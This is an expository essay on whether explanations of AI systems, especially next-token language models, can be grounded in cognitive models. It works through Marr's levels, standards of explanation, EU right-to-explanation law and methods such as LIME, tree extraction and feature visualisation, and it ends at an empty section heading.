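# Can explanations of AI be grounded in cognitive models? The case of language models trained to predict the next word

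## Background: opaque language models and what a cognitive model is

Explainable AI is a field that develops methods for showing what an opaque AI system does, why it does it and how it works. A system is opaque when people know its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a prominent example. Cognitive science has faced a similar difficulty with humans for some seventy years, and one of its main responses is to build cognitive models, which are mathematical or computational descriptions of the process that turns a system's inputs into its behaviour. In *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Budding and Zednik (2024) proposed that explainable AI should build such models of machines. Whether that can work for language models depends partly on how engineers build and train them, and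 partly on whose cognition the model is supposed to describe.

### Opacity

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the system that matter for explaining it. Opacity therefore depends on what a person knows, and the same system can be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer. Neural networks are often opaque to their engineers too. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the training data and the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network does. An engineer can read every weight and still not know what each contributes, because the weights interact in nonlinear ways.

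OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the company launched its model GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. Nobody had intended this, and OpenAI did not at first know the cause. Its staff later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. A reward meant to encourage the personality's playful style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy instructions, and many examples of it appeared in the training data of a later model.

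This explains well how the model acquired its habit, but not what happens inside the network when "goblin" becomes a likely next word halfway through an answer. OpenAI's remedies also bypassed the network's internal workings. The company withdrew the reward, filtered creature words out of the training data and, for a model it had already begun to train, added a written instruction against using them.

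### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, one common method cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The list of possible tokens is fixed in advance. It has 250,624 entries in the larger models of *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), an openly documented family of language models, so those models output 250,624 probabilities that add up to one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

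Next-word prediction, strictly next-token prediction, is the task of giving high probability to the token that actually follows. Training minimises a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions in the training text. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms). A probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a lower loss means the network gives the training text a higher probability. The formula has no terms for grammar, facts or reasoning, and two networks that assign the same probabilities have the same loss even if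 they compute those probabilities differently.

These networks are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each vector has 6,144 numbers and passes through 61 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier positions into the vector at the current one. It does this through units called heads, which work in parallel and each have their own weights. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate this with the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" occurred earlier. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the end of the text into probabilities for the next token.

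A network's weights stay the same after training, but its activations, the vectors it computes on the way from input to output, differ with every text. Researchers with access to a network can record all of its activations and overwrite some of them mid-computation to see how the output changes, a degree of precision that neuroscientists rarely have with brains.

### Base models and post-training

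Base models are language models trained only to predict the next word. People often describe language models that way, but the leading chatbots of late 2026 have also gone through post-training, a set of later stages that use instructions, human ratings or tasks with checkable answers.

The K2 Team describes the whole training sequence for a model with 375 billion parameters. The team first pre-trained it to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The pre-training data included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so it was not simply a sample of human writing. Next, the team used reinforcement learning in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning. In each domain, a copy of the model acted in an environment,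 an automatic verifier scored the outcome, and an update made successful behaviour more probable. The team then merged the copies into one network and trained it further on demonstrations.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts post-training methods by what they use as a judge. Supervised fine-tuning has no judge, only examples to imitate. Preference tuning uses a learned judge of what people like, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, such as a test that a piece of code must pass. Supervised fine-tuning normally keeps the next-token loss and applies it to chosen demonstrations. Reinforcement learning changes the target by raising the probability of tokens that led to a high score, whether or not any existing text continues that way. The network still outputs a distribution over the next token, which is probably why people still describe it as predicting the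 next word, although that description is correct only about the form of the output and not about what the training aimed at.

The large companies publish less, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose using reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus.

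The share of training that comes after pre-training varies. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the development of Olmo 3, another open family. The shared base of the 32-billion-parameter version took about 1.12 million hours of processor time, including some fine-tuning on worked reasoning. The later stages for the reasoning model took about 97,000 hours, roughly 8% of the total. By contrast, the software company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training its coding model used more computation than pre-training the base model. Computation is also only a rough guide to how much a stage of training affects a model's behaviour. The goblins came from one reward for one optional style, but they appeared well outside that style. A cognitive model that fits a base model may therefore fail for the chatbot that a company makes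 from it, so researchers need to test it on the chatbot as well.

### Marr's levels of analysis

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision, distinguished three levels at which a system can be understood, and most of the literature on cognitive models and AI uses his terms. One of his examples was a cash register. The computational level describes what problem the machine solves and why that one. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order in which items are rung up, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recall in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and what steps it uses to add them. For example, it might add decimal digits from right to left with a carry, or it might work in binary. The implementational level describes the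 parts that carry out these steps, such as gears or transistors.

Marr's levels constrain each other only loosely. Several procedures can compute the same sum, and the same procedure can run on gears or chips. Marr also thought that we can't understand a system by studying only its parts. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) quotes his remark that the feathers and wings of birds make sense only to someone who understands aerodynamics.

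Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. The training objective belongs to the computational level, the representations and processes that the network has acquired to the algorithmic level, and its units and weights to the level of implementation. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers seem to know all three levels already, since they understand the hardware, wrote the matrix multiplications and chose the loss, yet nobody can predict from these what a large model will be able to do. This is partly because the matrix multiplications are the same for every transformer of a given design, whatever it has learned. They do not distinguish a network that adds two numbers digit by digit from one that has memorised the answers. Engineers still lack the algorithmic description that would distinguish them.

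### Cognitive models and cognitive architectures

Cognitive models belong at the algorithmic level. Budding and Zednik take them to represent processes that a system's hardware carries out and that cause its behaviour, so a good model must both reproduce the behaviour and correspond to the system's internal causal structure. They also warn against confusing cognitive models with mental models, the pictures of the world inside someone's head, which psychologists sometimes call "cognitive models" too. For example, a taxi driver's mental map of a city is a mental model, while a scientist's theory of how the driver picks a route is a cognitive model.

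The drift-diffusion model of simple choices is a small example. Someone watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to say whether it is moving left or right. According to the model, a running total of evidence, x, starts at zero. In each instant the display adds a little to it, on average at a rate v, along with random noise of size s. When x reaches +a the person answers "right", and at −a "left". If the dots are in fact moving right, two formulas follow:

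probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

When v and s both equal 1 and the threshold a is 1, the person is right 88% of the time and needs 0.76 units of time on average. Raising the threshold to 2 increases accuracy to 98%, but the decision takes 1.93 units, about two and a half times as long. The model thus derives the familiar trade-off between speed and accuracy from a process. It also predicts that telling people to be careful should change a but not v, and that blurring the dots should lower v. A curve drawn through the same data would fit just as well but would not yield these predictions. An investigator can then examine the second side of the fit by looking for brain activity that climbs towards a threshold in this way.

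A cognitive architecture is a general computer model of the mind's fixed parts, such as its memories and its way of selecting rules, within which researchers build models of single tasks. Soar, which dates from the 1980s, is among the best known. To model how someone does subtraction, a researcher writes the rules for subtraction, and Soar supplies the memory and the machinery that picks a rule at each step. Engineers also use the word "architecture" for the layout of a transformer, but that layout fixes how vectors pass from layer to layer and is not meant as a model of the mind. Keller and Eisenmann contrast Soar, which explicitly stores and manipulates symbols, with language models, which represent information as vectors. A transformer's design does not guarantee that the trained model contains anything corresponding to Soar's rules or memories.

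### Whose cognition the model describes

"Grounding explanations in cognitive models" can mean three things, which the literature does not always distinguish. The cognitive model may describe the AI's own processing, it may describe human reasoning and be used as a description of the AI, or it may describe the person who reads the explanation. Each of these claims needs its own test.

The cognitive models Budding and Zednik have in mind describe the AI's own processing. For example, a simple model of how an AI answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" has two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested a language model on 100 questions of this form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. An automated method found a group of internal features that represented the middle step for 97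 of the questions. Suppressing such a group made the correct answer less probable, and doubling its activity made the answer more probable. Interventions like these are the natural test of a two-step model, because the model could give the right capitals even if the network did not use Texas as a middle step.

A model of human reasoning is based on experiments on people and may not fit a language model. Ku and colleagues mention one reason to try applying it. People are more inclined to call an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and language models show the same bias. A psychologist's account of that bias might therefore predict a language model's errors quite well. It could still be wrong about the process, since a network trained on what biased reasoners have written might reproduce their judgments in some other way. The informative comparisons use problems where the human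 process and mere imitation of its results would lead to different answers.

A model of the reader describes the person who receives the explanation, rather than the network or people in general. Zednik's example is a system that scores loan applications. The bank's decision-maker has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about income or address counted, and the engineer needs to know which internal variables to change to repair the system. A cognitive model of any of these people would describe what they already know and what they will infer from a given sentence or chart. The test is whether they can predict or correct the system better after reading the explanation. Such a model can be entirely accurate about the reader even when the explanation is false about the machine, and it would be just as useful to someone who wanted to write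 a convincing falsehood.

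## What an explanation of an AI system must do

A bank can explain a refused loan in many ways, and people disagree about what makes an explanation good. *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) describes this as a long-standing philosophical debate that AI has recently revived. On one view, an explanation should let people predict what the system will do. On other views, it should show what would have changed the output, describe the parts that produced it, or help a particular person understand it. An explanation can meet one of these demands but not another, as an invented case shows.

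The bank runs a neural network on every loan application. The network receives a dozen facts about the applicant, including net monthly income, monthly repayments on existing debts and the date of the last house move, and outputs "accept" or "refuse". It outputs "refuse" whenever repayments exceed 40% of income, but the bank does not know this. One applicant earns €2,000 a month and repays €900, which is 45%, so the bank turns her down. Real scoring models are more complicated, but a rule this simple makes it easy to see which explanations are right.

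### Predicting the decision

Suppose an analyst who sees only applications and decisions notices that the bank refuses nearly everyone who moved house in the past year. This pattern matches the network's output in 950 of 1,000 past applications, because people who have just moved often have a new loan. It also correctly predicts the applicant's refusal, since she moved five months ago. The analyst has found a surrogate model, which is a simpler model fitted to an AI system's inputs and outputs to describe the system. This model may be enough if the bank only wants to forecast next month's refusals.

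The house move is the wrong explanation for her refusal. If she waits until she has lived at her address for a year and applies again with the same income and debts, the analyst's rule predicts "accept", but the network still outputs "refuse". The category "recent mover" came from the analyst. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, warn that people make the same mistake with language models when they compress the network into categories they can read and then assume the model uses those categories.

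Asking for better predictions, including predictions about unfamiliar applicants, comes close to asking for a claim about causes, because the rule would have to hold when circumstances change. The analyst's rule would soon fail if the bank began to attract people who had moved without borrowing.

### What would have changed the decision

The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential account of causal claims called interventionism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) states that, on this account, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other variables stay fixed. The relation has a direction. Lowering the applicant's repayments changes the output, but overwriting the output does not change her repayments.

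The house move fails this test because changing only its date leaves the output at "refuse". Either cutting her repayments to €800 or raising her income to €2,250 would change it to "accept". An explanation that mentions repayments and income therefore lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and for Woodward that is what makes it explanatory.

However, changing a model's input is different from changing the facts it describes. If the applicant enters a false figure for her repayments, the output changes but her chance of defaulting does not. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) separates claims about a single fitted model, the sample of data, the wider population and causes in the world, and requires stronger evidence at each step. "Her repayments caused the refusal" is a claim about the bank's network, and it can be true even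 if high repayments do not cause defaults. Another network could forecast defaults just as accurately from other facts and accept her. To account for such differences, the paper combines explanations of many models that fit the data about equally well. It claims to recover patterns in the population this way, not causes.

### Parts that correspond to parts

Two networks could follow the 40% rule by different steps. One divides repayments by income and compares the result with 0.4. The other multiplies income by 0.4 and compares the repayments with the result. Both give the same output for every applicant with an income, so we couldn't tell them apart by changing an application form. But the explanation "the network works out a debt ratio" is true only of the first.

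A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, what each part does and how they are organised to produce the system's behaviour. In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed that a model must meet the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement to explain in this way. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) states the requirement as a correspondence between some or all of the model's variables and dependencies and the actual components, activities, organisation and causal structure of the target system. Craver uses the term "phenomenal model" for a model that fits the behaviour without meeting this requirement.

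An engineer can find out which network the bank has by changing the value computed at its first step. She replaces the refused applicant's value with the one the network computes for someone who earns €4,000 and repays €2,000. If the value is a ratio, it is 0.5 and the output stays at "refuse". If it is an allowance, it is €1,600, far more than the applicant's €900, and the output changes to "accept". This is an intervention in Woodward's sense on an internal variable, so the mechanistic standard is more an application of Woodward's account to the inside of a system than a rival to it. Millière and Buckner likewise treat changing parts one by one as the way to learn what each contributes.

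Showing that the ratio can be calculated from the network's activations would not be enough. The engineer could do the same with the second network, because its activations contain both income and repayments, even though it never divides one by the other. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of evidence to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might be able to do it, but that does not mean the pond represents the word.

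Language models offer some real examples of the mapping, such as the induction head. When a token recurs, this kind of attention head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. In *Making sense of transformer success*, Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025) count this account as a mechanistic explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They contrast it with functional explanations, which break an ability down into simpler abilities and need not identify the parts responsible. They also argue that cognitive scientists use these same strategies to explain human intelligence.

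The words "some or all" in the mapping requirement do not settle whether it is enough for a model with twenty variables to match the network at only one. It is probably best to judge each claim separately and credit the model only with the correspondences that someone has tested.

Until the engineer runs her test, the debt-ratio account is a how-possibly explanation. It describes steps that could produce the decisions, whereas a how-actually explanation describes the steps that do. How-possibly explanations are useful when someone has claimed that something is impossible. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* treats language models as evidence of how a system could come to handle human language, and considers that evidence more credible when models of different designs behave alike. But such agreement can't show that people handle language the same way. To show that, the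 model would have to map onto the human mind or brain.

### Understanding and idealisation

If the bank sent the applicant every weight in the network, the list would be complete and accurate. She would still learn nothing from it, because even engineers cannot tell what each weight contributes.

This suggests judging an explanation by what a given person can do with it. Pafla and colleagues imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace adds one point, a raised level of troponin (a blood marker of heart damage) adds one, and age over 65 adds half a point. A clear non-cardiac cause subtracts one point. Patients with two or more points get a same-day review by a cardiologist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and if the troponin result comes back high, the nurse can see the score rise to 2.5 and tell the doctor why. The clinic then adds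 a chatbot, which gives fluent reasons for its advice. When the doctor asks whether changing the troponin result alone would change the advice, the chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture.

Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable if it gives people stable things to change and check. Their clinic example is a thought experiment rather than a trial, and they criticize open-ended chat, not every use of a language model. Their standard rules out fluent reasons that nobody can test, but a system could meet it even if its internal workings were opaque, as long as its answers changed dependably with its inputs.

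Explanations that people can use are often idealised, which means they deliberately omit or even misstate details. Suppose the bank's real limit were 38% for people on temporary contracts and 41% for everyone else, but the bank told everyone it was 40%. This would do most applicants no harm. But if our applicant were on a temporary contract and cut her repayments to €780, or 39% of her income, the bank would refuse her again. The simplification would be acceptable for a student of banking but not for her, because it changes the answer to her question.

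### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also be easy to understand but untrue. The bank might tell the applicant that people with her level of savings often fall behind. She has few savings, so she finds this convincing, but the network never received a figure for savings. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation of a language model plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. In these terms, the bank's explanation is plausible but not faithful. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a network gave weight to the hour at which people applied, a faithful explanation would mention it, and most applicants would think it absurd.

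Faithfulness depends on how much an explanation claims. "Your repayments were too high for your income" is faithful for both of the networks described above, but "We calculated your debt ratio" is faithful only for the one that divides. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a real language model has no known true account of its reasoning to compare an explanation with. They consider faithfulness critical where an error could do serious harm, for example when a doctor relies on a system to choose a treatment.

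The problem also arises with ordinary credit scores. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, CK, whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court hearing her case, this information showed that she had very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay. Someone who did not know about the refusal could not have learned this from the explanation alone. An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, CK's value on each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account.

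### Different questions about the same system

Zednik argues that the decision-maker, the applicant and the engineer in his loan-scoring example need different explanations because they ask different questions. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (journal version, 2021) assigns the questions "what" and "why" to Marr's computational level, "how" to the algorithmic level and "where" to the implementation level. In the invented bank, the 40% rule is enough for the applicant, but an engineer who has to raise the limit for one group of customers needs to know the steps and where the network carries them out.

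Explanations also differ in ways that depend little on who is asking. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), classifies explanations in language model research along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies these axes to research on in-context learning and on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts to solve new ones much later in training. Temporal scope separates an account of training, such as OpenAI's account of the goblins, from an account of a single output. For example, the bank's network may have learned its 40% limit from the decisions of past loan officers. That would explain where the limit came from but not how the network applies it. Two explanations that differ on these axes may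 both be correct.

No single standard serves all these purposes, but an explanation must still meet the standard for the claim it makes. The analyst's rule about house moves, for example, forecasts well but gives a false reason. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) argues for work on the field's foundations, and the choice of standard is one of them. Budding and Zednik hold that trust in an AI system requires both prediction and intervention.

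### What European law requires

CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. But the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation must therefore be faithful and comprehensible, and testing how changes to the inputs affect the result may be enough to provide it. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much to disclose.

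Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide the explanation, and the right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for companies from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, notes that these uses include credit scoring, and that the right extends to cases where a person makes the final decision on the basis of a score. An agency that supplies scores would probably count as a deployer too. Article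 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so a contributor to AlgoSoc questions how much it adds to the GDPR but still expects it to be useful.

The starting date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, but kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so, read literally, it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the rules on those systems without mentioning Article 86. A lender could try to argue that the right has nothing to apply to until then.

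Article 86 does not name a standard of explanation and, according to the manual, gives companies no detailed instructions. The best clue is in the Act's preamble, where legislators wrote that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171* shows. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. This implies that the affected person must be able to understand the explanation, and that it must be faithful, since nobody can effectively contest a decision by disputing a reason that played no part in it. It does not seem to require a description of the network's internal parts. The system's role in the procedure depends partly on what the bank's staff do, such as whether they ever overrule the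 score, and no model of the network could supply that information.

A bank with a simple scoring model could probably meet both laws without a cognitive model, by changing one figure at a time and reporting which changes reverse the decision. This would be much harder if the bank had a language model read the applicant's letters and bank statements. There are endless ways to vary a letter, and testing a few may not show how the system will respond to others. With a tested account of how the system gets from the documents to a decision, the bank could work out which variations to try.

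## The argument that explainable AI needs cognitive models

Budding and Zednik think that explainable AI mostly lacks accounts of this kind, because its established methods study either a system's behaviour or its internal parts. Their argument has five steps:

1. Trustworthy AI requires people to be able to predict what a system does and to control it.
2. "Top-down" methods, which start from a system's behaviour, predict that behaviour but do not show where inside the system to intervene.
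3. "Bottom-up" methods, which start from a system's units and connections, permit some interventions but do not predict its overall behaviour.
4. A good cognitive model has to fit both the behaviour and the internal causal structure, so it supports both prediction and intervention.
5. Explainable AI should therefore build cognitive models.

The dual constraint is the demand that a model fit on both sides. Budding and Zednik compare the tasks of cognitive scientists and AI researchers, who both have to explain complicated nonlinear systems that learn from their surroundings and adapt to them. The argument does not assume that AI resembles human intelligence, so someone who believes that language models do not think at all could still accept it.

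### LIME

Budding and Zednik's main example of a top-down method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it as a way to explain a single output of any classifier without looking inside the classifier. Suppose a classifier rates a film review as probably positive. LIME makes many copies of the review with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records the probabilities. It then fits a simple model to these results, usually a weighted sum of a few words, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. LIME presents the weights of these words as the explanation of the rating.

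Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, and g(z′) is the simple model's output given only a list of the words that remain. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original x grows, and σ determines how quickly. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues applied by ruling out explanations with more than a fixed number of words.

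An invented classifier shows what can go wrong. It gives the text "not bad" a probability of 0.8 of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting sum gives "not" a weight of 0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0, although deleting "bad" from the original halves the probability. The weight is 0 because "bad" raises the probability when it follows "not" and lowers it by the same amount when it stands alone. If each deletion halves a version's importance, "bad" gets a weight of 0.13 instead. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which the user chooses. A very small σ can also cause problems. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that LIME's simple model may degenerate as σ approaches zero. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, still lists stability and fidelity among LIME's major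 problems, but also describes variants that improve on both.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input. But to check LIME, they trained classifiers that used at most ten known words for any review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words.

Budding and Zednik's main objection would apply even if LIME fitted perfectly. LIME might show that pointy ears matter when a system labels a picture "cat", but the system might not contain anything that represents pointy ears. An engineer who wanted to change how the system handles ears would not know which part to alter.

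People have nevertheless used LIME to improve a system. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of unseen posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, partly because it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". Crowd workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words to delete. After three rounds of deletion and retraining, which took just under 11 minutes per classifier, the new versions did much better on the web pages. The workers had changed what the classifier could learn from without directly changing its internal parts. Budding and Zednik's second step is therefore correct about the "surgical" interventions on internal elements that it describes, but not about interventions in general.

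### Decision-tree extraction

A decision tree sorts inputs by applying a series of tests, where each result determines the next test. LIME explains one output at a time, whereas tree extraction produces a single tree that imitates a system on all inputs.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, an early method for imitating a trained network with a decision tree. TREPAN replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's own answers, since the tree has to copy the network's mistakes too. It adds questions where they will improve the imitation most. To find these places, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach each end point of the tree by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. An end point that receives 30% of inputs with 20% disagreement scores 0.06, so TREPAN expands it before one that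 receives 10% with 40% disagreement, which scores 0.04. Ordinary tree-building runs short of examples deep in the tree, but TREPAN can generate new inputs that satisfy all the earlier questions and use the network to classify them. It stops at an end point when nearly all inputs there very probably belong to one class.

Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 questions. On four datasets, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the extracted tree and 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. Budding and Zednik say that such a tree can approximate a system as precisely as desired, but a more precise tree generally needs more questions and is harder to read. When one tree is a poor match, Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability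 in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, use a separate small tree for each region of the inputs.

For tree extraction, Budding and Zednik cite a different paper, *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), which trains a new network that a small tree can imitate rather than explaining an existing one. Its method penalises the network during training according to the average number of questions a tree needs to reproduce the network's output.

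*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) claims that a tree which approximates a system well also mirrors its computation. The two bank networks are a counterexample because they reach the same decisions by different steps. TREPAN could not tell them apart, and the same tree cannot mirror both computations. Extracted trees can still reveal problems. Bastani and colleagues extracted one from a diabetes risk model and found a causal issue that a physician confirmed.

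### Feature visualisation

Budding and Zednik's example of a bottom-up method is feature visualisation, which they call feature optimization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it to neuroscientists' search for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire most strongly.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) applied the method to GoogLeNet, a network that classifies images. They chose a unit in the network and started with an image of random noise. A program then calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusted the pixels to increase it, and repeated this many times. Without restrictions, the result is a noisy pattern that activates the unit but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore add restrictions, such as a penalty for sharp differences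 between neighbouring pixels.

The images can mislead. One unit appeared to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that single neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

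Even if we correctly describe what excites a unit, we learn little about what the network does with it. The fur unit might help the network recognise dogs, or it might have little effect on later layers. An engineer could find out by suppressing the unit and watching the output, but this would show the effect of only one unit. Budding and Zednik are right that the method does not predict how a network behaves as a whole. It is also harder to apply to language models, because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot be changed by a tiny amount.

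### Building a model from both sides

In one possible cognitive model of the film classifier, the classifier judges the tone of the adjective, then reverses it if "not" comes first. This model predicts that "not dull" will count as positive, even if nobody has tried it. It also predicts that the output will become negative if an engineer changes the internal value for tone from negative to positive and leaves "not" in place. LIME and tree extraction could yield the first prediction but not the second. Feature visualisation might find the units for tone without showing that "not" reverses their effect.

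Probably the best reason to want a single cognitive model for both prediction and intervention is that it can predict the side effects of an intervention in advance, at least within the behaviour it covers. A company could instead predict with an extracted tree and intervene with a bottom-up method, but the tree describes the system before the intervention. Once an engineer had suppressed some units, the company would have to test the altered system again to learn what else had changed.

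Budding and Zednik call developing cognitive models a poorly understood "dark art", but they recommend two strategies for it. The philosopher Robert Cummins described the first, functional analysis, which breaks a complex capacity into simpler ones, then breaks those down in turn. Cummins called the organised set of simpler capacities a "program", according to *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument*. In *Analysis and Subsumption in the Behaviorism of Hull*, he argues that psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, and that general laws are better suited to explaining why a system changes from one state to another.

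For example, someone can multiply 14 by 12 by adding 14 × 10 and 14 × 2, or by squaring 13 and subtracting 1. Both programs give 168, so the right answer does not show which one the person used. The second is convenient only if the two numbers differ by an even number, so someone who relies on it should find 14 × 13 harder. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to narrow down the possible programs. The analysis is complete when they can match the simplest capacities to particular parts of the system. Budding and Zednik's example from AI is research that identifies in-context learning as one ability involved in next-word prediction and traces it to induction heads.

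The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer called the other strategy "tools to theories" in 1991. A researcher takes a procedure that already works in engineering, proposes that the mind uses it too, and then looks for traces of it in the brain. One of Budding and Zednik's examples is Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a probability by drawing many random cases and counting how often something happens.

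A procedure's usefulness is a reason to test whether a system follows it, but isn't evidence that it does. Engineers know many procedures for adding numbers, sorting lists and analysing sentences, so they can easily propose candidates for how a language model does these tasks. But training favours whatever weights reduce the loss, and the resulting procedure may not be one that engineers know. Budding and Zednik hope that tools to theories will at least narrow the choice of models for causal abstraction, a method that makes matching changes to a simple causal model and a network and compares the results. They concede that something as complex as next-word prediction may allow too many candidates for the method to be feasible. They also warn that an ability may be spread over many layers, and that changing one part of a network could seriously disrupt the rest.

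### Trust, prediction and control

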